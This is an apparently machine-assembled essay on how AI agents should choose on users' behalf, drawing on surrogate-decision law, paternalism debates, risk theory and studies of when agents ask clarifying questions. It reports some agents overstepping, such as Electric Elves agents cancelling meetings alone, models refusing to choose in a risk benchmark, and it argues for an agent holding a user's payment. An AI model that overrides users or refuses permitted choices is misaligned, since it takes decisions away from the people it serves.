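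### Three requests on which the standards disagree

A man has ordered takeaway on almost every weeknight this year. He has told his agent that he wants to clear his credit card debt by summer, and that he regrets the takeaways whenever a bill arrives. Now he asks it to "sort out dinner this week". Five takeaways would cost $125, and groceries for five dinners $45. On a literal reading, substituted judgment favours takeaway, because that's what he would order. Best interests favours groceries, and so does the endorsed life approach, since he regards the habit as a mistake.

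If the agent can reach him, it should give him both prices and ask which he wants. He might choose takeaway because he will be working until nine all week, which the agent could not have known. If he can't answer before the grocer's last delivery slot, the agent could buy groceries for one dinner. This follows his stated aim, and he can still order takeaway on the other nights.

In the second case, a woman who has paid for extra legroom on every flight for three years asks for the cheapest flight to Chicago. The cheapest ticket costs $95, and one with more legroom costs $140. A program that learned from her bookings would probably choose the $140 ticket, much as some agents recommended more expensive flights to richer users who had asked for the cheapest. Her bookings are evidence of her taste, but she has decided what she wants for this flight, so the agent should buy the $95 ticket and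 mention that legroom costs $45 more.

People sometimes use "cheapest" loosely. If the $95 ticket required a night on an airport bench, the agent would have good reason to doubt that she meant it literally and should ask. Her wish for legroom is a weaker reason for doubt, because she knew about legroom when she made the request.

The third user has never considered the exchange. Her agent orders her groceries, and the supermarket offers $8 off every weekly shop, or $416 a year, if it may sell her purchase history to advertisers. Substituted judgment doesn't help the agent much, because she has never put a price on this kind of privacy. The best-interests standard doesn't help much either, because reasonable people disagree about what that privacy is worth. The agent should ask her. If it must decide before she answers, declining costs her $8 and leaves the offer open for next week, whereas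 she can't get the data back once advertisers have it.

### Substituted interests

Surrogates and lawmakers have also tried to combine the two standards. Daniel Sulmasy, a doctor and ethicist, and Lois Snyder proposed in 2010 that surrogates stop trying to reproduce the patient's choice. Under their "substituted interests" model, as Sim and Wrigley explain it, the surrogate describes the patient's values, relationships and known wishes, and the doctor describes the patient's condition and prospects. Together they work out what would be best for the patient given those values.

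In an interview for Medical Ethics Advisor's *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests* (2010), Sulmasy said that families can't know very well what a patient would have wanted, but they do know what kind of person she is. He also thought that surrogates who have to decide alone feel "abandoned to their own autonomy" and that a doctor's recommendation seems to help them.

The model comes close to the endorsed life approach and has a similar weakness. A doctor who recommends a treatment may steer the family towards what he would want himself, and Sulmasy and Snyder acknowledge that critics could see this as a return to medical paternalism. Sim and Wrigley think any paternalism in it would be "soft", meaning it aims at what the patient would consider best, unlike hard paternalism, which aims at what the proxy considers best.

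An agent using this model would favour groceries for the man with the credit card debt. When it asks him, it might also recommend them and point out that they would put $80 towards his debt. Some users would welcome that and others would find it intrusive. Sulmasy and Snyder suggest that patients should state in advance whether they want others to follow their preferences strictly or loosely. A user could do the same, for example by telling her agent that her budget is strict but her preference for aisle seats is flexible.

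### The 2017 guardianship act

A court appoints a guardian to make decisions for an adult, known as the ward, who can't make them. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for US states to adopt, revised its guardianship act in 2017. An earlier version required guardians to consider the ward's wishes and values and to act in the ward's best interest at all times. *The UPC Substituted Judgment/Best Interest Standard for Guardian Decisions* argues that these two requirements together failed in practice to promote self-determination. One likely reason is that a guardian could consider the ward's wishes and then do something else.

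The 2017 act puts the two standards in order. Under Maine Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult*, which enacts it in that state, a guardian proceeds as follows:

1. He makes the decision that he reasonably believes the adult would make if able. He considers her past and present directions, preferences, opinions, values and actions, as far as he knows them or can reasonably find them out.
2. He departs from that decision if it would "unreasonably harm or endanger" her welfare or her personal or financial interests.
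3. If he departs from it, or can't work out what she would decide, he acts in her best interest. He then considers what professionals and people who care about her tell him, what she would have considered herself, and what a reasonable person in her circumstances would consider, including the consequences for others.

Washington's version, *Duties of guardian for adult* (Revised Code of Washington, 2019), also bars guardians from replacing the ward's moral, religious or philosophical views with their own.

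The word "unreasonably" allows the guardian to follow a decision that does some harm. If a woman always spent $60 a month on lottery tickets, her guardian could presumably keep buying them. He couldn't spend the $2,000 a month that pays for her care on them, even if she would have. An extra $80 on takeaway probably isn't unreasonably harmful, so a guardian would order it if he thought the man would have. The act and the substituted interests model therefore lead to different decisions about the takeaway, though both try to respect the man's own values.

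The act is also less suited to users than it first appears. A guardian has to replace a very harmful decision because the ward can't reconsider it. A user can reconsider, so an agent that foresees the same harm should first warn her.

### The best interpretation of will and preferences

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention on disability rights, would abolish the best-interests standard altogether. In its first general comment, in 2014, it said that when nobody can determine what an adult wants even after significant efforts, whoever decides must rely on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The committee also wants countries to stop letting substitutes decide for disabled people and to help disabled people make their own decisions.

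Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome in Virginia, sought this kind of support. Under her guardianship, she had to live in a group home, where, she said, staff took away her phone and laptop. In 2013 she won a court case that let her live with friends who would help her make her own decisions. An agent gives similar support on a small scale when it explains how two hotels differ and waits for an answer.

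The committee's rule is harder to apply to someone who wants incompatible things. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has argued that a person's will, meaning her settled values, can conflict with her current preferences. The man with the credit card debt has a will to repay it and a preference for takeaway, and the rule doesn't determine which the agent should follow. The rule also can't be applied to a person who has left no evidence of her will. A surrogate would then probably have to ask what most people want, which is close to the generic form of best interests.

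### Whether a guardian is an agent in all but name

Under substituted judgment, a guardian must decide as the ward would, which looks much like the job of an agent who carries out a user's wishes. In *Is a Guardian the Alter Ego of the Ward?*, Frolik (2007) suggests that this standard may bind a guardian to the ward's preferences even more closely than an agent is bound to a principal's.

In Frolik's example, Pearl goes trekking in Nepal for a month and leaves her investments with Ida, an adviser. Before Ida sells a stock and buys a bond, she has to ask whether the trade is within her authority, serves Pearl's interests and is loyal to her. She doesn't have to ask whether Pearl would have made the same trade. A guardian who followed substituted judgment would look at Pearl's habits. If she had rarely bought bonds, he should not buy this one, even if he thought it a sound investment.

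Frolik notes that courts don't usually apply substituted judgment so strictly to investments. They expect a guardian to invest as a trustee would, because nobody can know what the ward would have bought under today's conditions, and because guardian and ward both want a good return for a suitable risk. Courts rely more on the ward's own wishes when the guardian wants to give away the ward's money or make decisions about her health. The same division makes sense for AI agents, which don't need to study a user's character to avoid a pointless bank fee but do need to before giving away her belongings.

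Another difference between guardians and agents is that a guardian's authority comes from a court, so a ward can't choose, instruct or dismiss the guardian. Pearl can do all of this with Ida. That control probably helps to justify Ida's greater freedom, since Pearl can rule out bonds before she leaves and object when she returns and sees her account. An AI agent that never tells its user which exchanges it made has a weaker claim to the same freedom.

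The New York case *In re Shah* (2000) shows how easily a guardian can replace a person's own wishes with what anyone would be expected to want. A man in his forties was in a coma, and his wife, who was also his guardian, wanted to transfer his assets to herself so that Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with little money, would pay for his care. The court approved because it thought anyone in his position would have done the same. Frolik points out that the court never asked whether he had personal reasons to refuse.

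In a 2004 case, the guardian of a man named Carl wanted to give Carl's assets to his nieces and nephew for a similar purpose. Carl had had little contact with them for years, had never made them such gifts, and had said he wanted the money to pay for his own care. The court refused, and rejected the idea that everyone would rather leave money to family, however distant, than spend it on their own care.

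Frolik sees some merit in relying on what most people would do, as the Patient Preference Predictor would. That may be the best method for a ward who left no evidence of their wishes. It is much harder to justify for a user who may disagree with most people and could say so in a few seconds.

### The case against paternalism

When a user has made up her mind, the agent knows what she wants but may think it is bad for her. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good isn't a sufficient reason to force him to do or not do something. People usually know their own circumstances best, and Mill also valued individuality, which suffers when everyone has to live by others' idea of a good life.

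Both concerns apply to AI agents. An agent can see that a man buys takeaway every night, but perhaps not that he spends his evenings looking after his father. Individuality also suffers more when a single model applies one idea of a good life to millions of users. And if users learn that an agent will use what they confide to override their instructions, they may stop confiding in it, which would make it worse at serving them.

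Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational agents should have a duty to act in the user's best interest, as doctors and lawyers do, but that even an agent with this duty should be an adviser, not a moral authority. If a user asks which vape is best, the agent can warn about the risks and still provide the information. Erickson would allow it to refuse illegal or highly unethical acts. For other harms, Erickson suggests considering how severe and likely they are, whether they are acute or chronic, and whether they also affect other people, but leaves open how much weight each factor should have.

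### A limited exception

Mill himself described a case where intervening is justified. A man is about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. We may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and he knows it, he should decide whether to cross.

A similar argument could justify delaying a very harmful instruction. Suppose that at two in the morning a user tells her agent to send $40,000, most of her savings, to a man she met online last week who says he is stranded abroad.

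1. If she is wrong about him, she will lose most of her savings and probably never get them back.
2. The agent has good evidence that she is mistaken about a fact, and not just that her values differ from other people's.
3. If she is right about him, waiting until morning will probably cost little.
4. The agent tells her at once what it is doing and why, and she can still send the money herself.
5. So the agent may hold the payment until morning.

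Suppose one in five such requests involves a fraud and a night's delay prevents half of the losses. The delay then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $40,000 = $4,000 per request. If it costs each user with a genuine reason $50, the average cost is 0.8 × $50 = $40 per request. If only one in fifty requests involved a fraud, the delay would still be worthwhile, because it would save an average of $400 and cost $49.

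These figures support delaying the payment but not refusing it permanently. If she has read the warning, slept on it and still wants to pay, the agent has less reason to think she has overlooked something. It might decline to send the money itself, as a friend might, but it shouldn't lock her account or pretend that the payment failed.

The second step keeps the exception narrow by preventing an agent from treating any large purchase it disapproves of as a harm to prevent. If someone understands the odds and wants to gamble away her savings anyway, the agent can only warn her. Some people will think this too permissive, especially if gambling is an addiction, and temporary impairment may be a further reason to delay. But the man who orders takeaway knows what it costs and how it affects his debt, so the exception gives the agent no right to delay his order.

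### What developers tell their models

OpenAI comes closest to asking first, since its *Model Spec* tells models to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda, but still clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback.

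When an OpenAI model can't ask, it falls back on what an average, reasonable person would want. This standard resembles the reasoning in *Shah* and the generic form of best interests, except that it concerns what people want rather than what is good for them. The average person might accept the supermarket's offer, since many people already let shops track their purchases in return for a discount. Limiting side effects is a good reason not to sell the user's data before she answers, but it doesn't help an agent choose between two hotels.

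Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on the user's long-term well-being, but if a legal activity would endanger only the user, Claude should generally err on the side of her autonomy. The constitution also allows reliance on Claude that the user would endorse on reflection. This approach looks most like substituted interests, because Claude considers what is good for the user but gives her own values a large role.

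The constitution's guidance on unrequested effects urges particular caution before destructive actions, but it helps less with the man's dinner. Anthropic regards enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive and paternalism as disrespectful, so a model could use the first concern to justify groceries and the second to justify takeaway. If the man can answer, the model can avoid both problems by giving him the prices and letting him choose. Otherwise, the constitution leaves the model to weigh the two concerns itself.

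Microsoft's rules are still a draft. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company released the 37-page text on 14 September 2026 to guide models from 2027. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on it. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

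Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* puts human control first, which resembles obedience more than either surrogate standard. If the man had set a firm dinner budget of $40, a model following that ranking would not buy the $45 groceries and would tell him why. Human control also counts against overriding him for his own good or replacing his instructions with an assumption about his tastes. But if he had set the budget at $150 and then stopped answering, both dinners would be within his limits, and the model couldn't choose between them by putting human control first.

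## Choosing between safe and risky options for someone else

To choose a plane ticket for a user, an agent has to know how she feels about risk as well as how much she would pay for comfort or time. Suppose she asks it to book a flight to a conference. A non-refundable ticket costs $300, a refundable one costs $380, and there is a 15% chance that she will have to cancel. The first ticket costs her $300 whether or not she goes. The second costs her $380 if she goes and nothing if she doesn't, which averages 0.85 × $380 = $323. The non-refundable ticket is $23 cheaper on average, but a cautious person may reasonably choose the refundable one.

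This can look backwards, since the non-refundable ticket is the one with a fixed cost. The cautious choice makes sense only if we count the trip as well as the fare. If the trip is worth $600 to her, she faces these outcomes:

| Ticket | She travels (85%) | She cancels (15%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable, $300 | gains $300 | loses $300 | gains $210 |
| Refundable, $380 | gains $220 | $0 | gains $187 |

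The refundable ticket costs her $80 more if she takes the trip and saves her $300 if she cancels. A cautious agent that looked only at fares would wrongly buy the nonrefundable ticket, because paying $380 would look like the worst outcome.

### Two ways to describe caution

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It describes caution with a curved utility function, on which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose the user has $600 to last the month, the trip is worth another $600 to her, and her utility is the natural logarithm of the total after paying for the ticket:

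- non-refundable: 0.85 × ln(900) + 0.15 × ln(300) ≈ 6.638
- refundable: 0.85 × ln(820) + 0.15 × ln(600) ≈ 6.662

The refundable ticket is better for her. If she had $5,000 instead of $600, the non-refundable one would be better by the same formula, because losing $300 would hardly change how much another dollar is worth to her.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that utilities and probabilities leave something out. Two people can value every outcome equally and still differ in how much they would risk for a good one. In her risk-weighted theory, an option with two possible outcomes is worth

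*u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)]

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* is the person's risk function, which turns that probability into a weight. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives the better outcome less weight than its probability, for example *p*². The weight on travelling then falls from 0.85 to 0.7225. If we measure utility in dollars, the tickets compare as follows:

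- non-refundable: −300 + 0.7225 × 600 = 133.5
- refundable: 0 + 0.7225 × 220 ≈ 159

If the trip is worth more than $380 to her, the refundable ticket is better whenever *r*(0.85) is below 300/380, or about 0.79.

An agent would look for different evidence depending on which theory describes its user. If her caution comes from a curved utility function, the agent can infer a lot about it from her bank balance. If it comes from her risk function, a rich user can be as cautious as a poor one, and the agent has to learn how cautious she is from her choices or her words.

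People's choices don't fit expected utility theory very well. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses a well-known example from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to these sums makes both choices maximise expected utility, but Buchak's theory can allow both.

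### When the agent doesn't know how cautious she is

Buchak also proposes a rule for deciding on someone else's behalf. If we know the person's attitude to risk, we should use it. If we don't, we should assume that she is as cautious as a reasonable person can be. Applied to an agent, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people differ widely in how cautious they are, and no argument shows that one level of caution is correct.
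2. If the agent takes a risk that some reasonable people would reject, the user may be one of them and could fairly complain.
3. If it takes only risks that every reasonable person would accept, she can't complain that it was reckless.
4. She can't fairly complain that it was too careful either.
5. So until it knows her attitude, the agent should act on the most cautious reasonable one.

Buchak guesses that a reasonable person could give the worse half of the possible outcomes up to about five times the weight of the better half. The function *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5 comes close to this limit. An agent using it would pay up to about $450 for a refundable ticket, while one that went by averages would pay at most $353.

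In support of the fourth step, Buchak imagines driving a carpool and finding that the back seatbelts are broken. She thinks she would need the passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but could fix the belts and arrive late without asking, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk. She admits that she doesn't know why only the risky choice should need permission. The example may also be persuasive partly because an injury in a crash is so much worse than a short delay.

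Clatterbuck and colleagues reject the fourth step. A client whose financial planner is too cautious has grounds for complaint, because she loses a chance of future income, which is the same kind of good as the money she already has. They think treating the lost chance as less important already assumes a strong aversion to risk. They also reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab, in which $10,000 invested in 1970 grows to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's maximum loss was 44%, compared with 14% for the conservative one. These portfolios are hypothetical, but a user whose agent had chosen the conservative one for 44 years without telling them would probably find some fault with that choice.

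Caution can also be wrong for someone in serious trouble. Suppose a user will lose her flat unless she has $1,000 by Friday. A 40% chance of $1,000 may then be better for her than a certain $500. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, describes Hecht's argument that we may take risks for people when a gamble could lift them to a minimally decent life. It also describes Jonker's opposite view that a person's vulnerability is an especially strong reason to be careful with her.

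Buchak has since offered a deeper reason for her rule. She argues that when we choose between gambles for someone, we are in effect distributing benefits among the people that person might turn out to be, and we may owe the most concern to the worst off. Thoma replies that this reasoning seems to require caution even for a user known to enjoy risk. In a conference talk in July, Buchak (2026) returned to the link between risk and distribution and proposed a single framework for known and unknown attitudes to risk.

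The rule seems most plausible when a loss would be severe and the agent knows almost nothing about the user. Buchak allows that reliable information about people like the user might justify taking more risk on the user's behalf, but she requires more evidence for this than for a matter of taste, such as choosing chocolate ice cream for a friend because you vaguely remember the friend having it once.

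### Whose proxy the agent is

The agent's developer may see the two tickets differently and consider the refundable one a waste of money. Suppose a million users each face this choice once. If the agent always buys the non-refundable ticket, about 850,000 users save $80 and about 150,000 lose $300 that they could have got back. Together they gain about $23 million, and if their cancellations are independent, the total will almost always be within $500,000 of that.

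Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes an underlying question, the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that can't be morally responsible for its choices makes them as a proxy for a human, but it is often unclear which one. The agent may stand in for an individual, such as its user, or for someone who controls many agents at once, such as a designer or regulator.

Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the first, which seems neither irrational nor immoral. But over a hundred such choices, always going to the second accident saves 150 people on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than the 100 the safe policy would save is less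 than 0.5%. A designer who sets the policy for all hundred cases would find it hard to defend the safe option.

If agents stand in for individual users, designers must knowingly build systems that almost certainly produce worse results overall. If agents stand in for designers, companies or governments impose one attitude toward risk on matters where people reasonably disagree, and users have to live with choices they wouldn't have made.

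There is a strong case that an agent spending one user's money represents that user rather than users as a group. The $23 million is a gain to the group, and none of it reaches the 150,000 people who lost their fares. The losses would average out for each user only if users shared them. For example, the developer could charge every user $45 and refund all the cancelled tickets. Everyone would then pay $345, which is less than the refundable fare, assuming that people didn't start cancelling more often. Without such a scheme, the agent would be making some users worse off so that others could save, rather than trading off one person's interests. The averaging also assumes that cancellations are independent, which would be false in an epidemic that kept many people at home at once.

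The wider view can also apply within one user's life, though. If she takes a hundred such flights, buying non-refundable tickets saves her $2,300 on average and has about a 96% chance of saving her money overall. Buchak accepts that repetition reduces risk and that we should judge a series of choices as a whole. So an agent can be as cautious as its user and still buy the non-refundable ticket for a frequent flyer, but not for someone who flies once a year and would struggle to replace $300.

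Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar choice for developers, who can build proxy agents or off-the-shelf tools. Proxy agents copy each user's attitude to risk. With off-the-shelf tools, the developer sets each tool's attitude to risk and users choose a tool from a menu, much as savers choose between investment funds. The researchers also list compromises, such as following the user's attitude within limits.

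The better design depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose an adviser makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's pension and wins. If the client was cautious only as a means of making money, she has lost nothing. If she objects to anyone gambling with her savings, the adviser has wronged her even though she is richer. Users probably differ on this, which favours letting them set the level of caution themselves.

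### What people do when they choose for others

Human helpers don't follow one rule about risk. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for others and for themselves. But this average hides differences between kinds of decision:

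| Kind of decision | Risk taken for others, compared with oneself | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | more | 0.57 |
| Medicine | less | 0.30 |
| Money | no clear difference | 0.04 |

People also took less risk for others than for themselves when the choice was about losses. That might lead them to buy a friend the refundable ticket. But nearly all the studies about money used small sums, so they are weak evidence of how people handle someone else's savings.

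In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, cautious participants took more risk for strangers than for themselves, and risk-seeking participants took less. Neither group changed how much risk they took when choosing for a friend. Thoma cites another meta-analysis, which found little relation between what people predicted others would choose and what they chose on others' behalf. Human practice therefore gives an agent no clear standard to copy, even if copying it were the right aim.

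### How cautious AI models are

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number of tokens for certain. They then estimated the certain amount at which each model was indifferent between the two. For GPT-4.1 this was 7.57 tokens, well below the gamble's average of 10, so the model was cautious. The amount was 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as perfect risk neutrality.

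Many recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, treated choices as arithmetic and responded little to what was at stake. Such a model might well buy the $300 ticket for everyone. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and responded more to context, but its indifference point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the amounts together or one at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. The gambles all had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what an agent does in a real task.

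*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) also found caution in two older models, ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini, which were more risk-averse than the people they were simulating. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 100 people on flying a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. Five of the six models kept nearly the same order from most to least cautious across all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The models also differed from one another less than the people did, so a user with an unusual attitude to risk may not find a model that shares it by default.

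An agent can instead learn a user's attitude to risk. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted their choices in 13 new pairs correctly 74% of the time from their earlier choices and 71% from their instructions. Two earlier choices were as informative as the instructions. Much of the difference arose because people struggled to put their preferences into words, and instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices.

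About half the participants were easier to predict from their choices, and a quarter from their instructions. When asked which of the two the agent should use, they chose the more accurate one no more often than chance. Even the better method was wrong about a quarter of the time. Predictions with that error rate may be tolerable for a $300 fare, but they are a weak basis for risking someone's savings without asking her.

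## When an agent should stop and ask

An agent that predicts a user's choices correctly three times out of four still has to decide whether to act on its prediction or ask her. Decision theorists treat this as a question about the value of information, which is how much an answer would improve the decision on average. The agent should ask when that value is greater than the burden of asking.

Suppose an agent is choosing between two rooms for the conference-goer. The wrong room would leave her $40 worse off, and answering a question takes $5 worth of her attention. If the agent is 60% confident in its choice, booking at once costs her 0.4 × $40 = $16 on average, so it should ask. At 95% confidence, the expected loss is only 0.05 × $40 = $2, so it should book. If *p* is the agent's confidence, *L* the loss from a wrong choice and *c* the cost of a question, asking is worthwhile when

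(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

In this example, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 1 − 5/40 = 87.5%.

The agent needs less confidence to book without asking if the user can cancel the booking. Suppose she has a 90% chance of noticing a wrong room and cancelling it in time, which costs her $5 in trouble. A wrong booking then costs her 0.1 × $40 + 0.9 × $5 = $8.50 on average. At 60% confidence, the expected loss is 0.4 × $8.50 = $3.40, so the agent should book first and tell her what it chose. The confidence it needs falls from 87.5% to about 41%. An agent choosing between two rooms is always at least 50% confident in one of them, so it would never need to ask.

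The agent should compare asking with the best action it could take without asking, which may not be the one that fits its best guess about what the user wants. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she would be glad to sell her late father's camera, for a gain of $100, and a 20% chance that losing it would be as bad for her as losing $1,000. Selling without asking would be as bad for her as losing $120 on average, so an agent that can't ask should keep the camera. But keeping it gives up an average gain of 0.8 × $100 = $80, which asking would recover. If being asked is as bad for her as losing $5, asking leaves her $75 better off on average than keeping the camera, so an agent with a safe default can still have a good reason to ask.

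One answer may also settle many later choices. At 95% confidence, asking about a single booking saves $2, but if the answer holds for ten similar bookings, asking saves $20 and is worth the interruption. An answer has no value if it can't change what the agent does, as when every plausible trade-off rate favours the same room.

### LookOut and the Electric Elves

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to office software. His program, LookOut, read each email that a user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment. Each response has one value if she wants an appointment and another if she doesn't. For illustration, suppose the values are:

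| Response | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fill in the appointment | 1 | 0 |

Doing nothing is then best below a probability of 29%, filling in the appointment is best above 89%, and asking is best in between. If she is concentrating on other work, so that an unwanted question is worth only 0.6, the program should ask only between 44% and 86%. Horvitz expected a user's attention to change the values in this way, and LookOut let users set the two thresholds themselves. The program also learned how long each user liked to spend on a message before it offered help. If a user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

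LookOut could drop the matter if nobody replied, but an agent that manages meetings often needs an answer by a deadline. Around 2000, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave researchers personal agents known as the Electric Elves. Each agent, called Friday, rescheduled its user's meetings, ordered meals and could volunteer the user to give a presentation. At first, a Friday either decided by itself or handed the decision to its user and waited. One cancelled a weekly research meeting after its user failed to reply in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

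*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the remedy, which was to pass control back and forth between the agent and its user. A Friday could ask its user, tell the other attendees that the meeting would start late, ask again, and decide by itself only if time ran out. It planned this sequence in advance, weighing the risk of a bad decision against the inconvenience of delay and the chance of a reply. The group used the system for more than six months. Some users wanted a guarantee that certain decisions would always come to them, so Scerri and colleagues added fixed rules that the agent's calculations couldn't override. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) reviews the project's lessons about privacy, autonomy and office manners.

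An agent running an errand can also keep an option open while it waits for the user's answer. The conference-goer's agent can reserve a refundable room before she replies, so she has somewhere to sleep even if she misses the message.

### Simulating the answer before asking

Language models make it possible to estimate the value of a question that nobody wrote in advance. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a method called REVOIR, which works as follows:

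1. A language model lists several things the user might want and gives each a weight, depending on how well it fits the conversation.
2. The model drafts some questions and simulates how a user with each of those wishes might answer.
3. For each simulated answer, it updates the weights and estimates how good its best action would then be.
4. It subtracts the cost of reading and answering the question, and asks only if the result is better than acting now.

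Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated home, where each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles appeared in its examples and 56% for new users. A model trained to ask good questions in these tasks satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked also did worse than REVOIR, by about six points, so asking more didn't by itself satisfy more preferences.

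Another test used ambiguous factual questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell, while it rose with every other method. This matches the hotel calculation, in which an easy correction makes it better to act first. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for longer without REVOIR, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve.

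A language model played the users in all these tests, and real people may answer less clearly. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful mainly for the follow-up it makes possible.

### How long a question keeps its value

In the cooking tests, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started work. An agent on a long task can also ask partway through, when it may know more but has less freedom to change course. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm this delay does. The researchers removed a piece of information from a task's instructions, then supplied it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. They ran more than 6,000 trials with four models on 84 tasks with incomplete instructions.

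The table gives the share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three attempts. A missing goal means the agent didn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it didn't know which data to use.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal, tool-use tasks | Missing input, tool-use tasks | Missing goal, software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% | 86% |
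| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal was worth 38 points after 10% of the steps, 10 points after 30% and nothing after 70%. Information about inputs was worth less at first but kept a little value until about halfway. Gulati and colleagues explain that nearly every step depends on the goal, whereas an agent can sometimes find a missing input by itself.

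They also write that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their software repair tasks, learning the goal after 90% of the steps still raised success from 46% to 71%. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference, partly because agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions. The steep drop may therefore be typical only of short tasks where a wrong start uses up most of the available steps.

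In 300 of the office sessions, the models could choose whether and when to ask, and they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%) despite asking less often, though other differences between the models could explain this.

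An agent should also avoid asking about a trade-off too early, because users form some preferences only once they see the options. If it asks before it has searched for hotels, the conference-goer will answer promptly, but she can't yet judge the trade-off. The agent can instead ask about the purpose of the trip at the start, then ask whether she wants the fourth star after it has found the two rooms but before it pays. Searching commits her to nothing, so little is lost by waiting to ask about price.

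An agent should also check whether it can find the answer without asking the user. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 steps in which customer-service agents lacked information. In 89.1% of them, the missing fact was in the agent's environment, for example in a booking record or an airline's rules. In the other 10.9%, only the user could supply it. Their method lists several things the user might mean. If these lead to different actions, the agent asks her. If her meaning is clear but the right action isn't, the agent looks for more facts. With a small model, this method succeeded 28.2% of the time, about 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took two fewer steps on average.

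A trade-off rate usually belongs to the 10.9%. An agent can look up what the better room costs and what the user paid last year, but records can't tell it what she would choose to pay now.

### Sharing one person's attention

Users increasingly run several agents at once, and these agents compete for the user's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one fact. An agent can search the user's records, ask her, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the fact. She is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

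Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain it, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if they do. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after five failures, 2%. If the agent has no other work left, the best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask the user.

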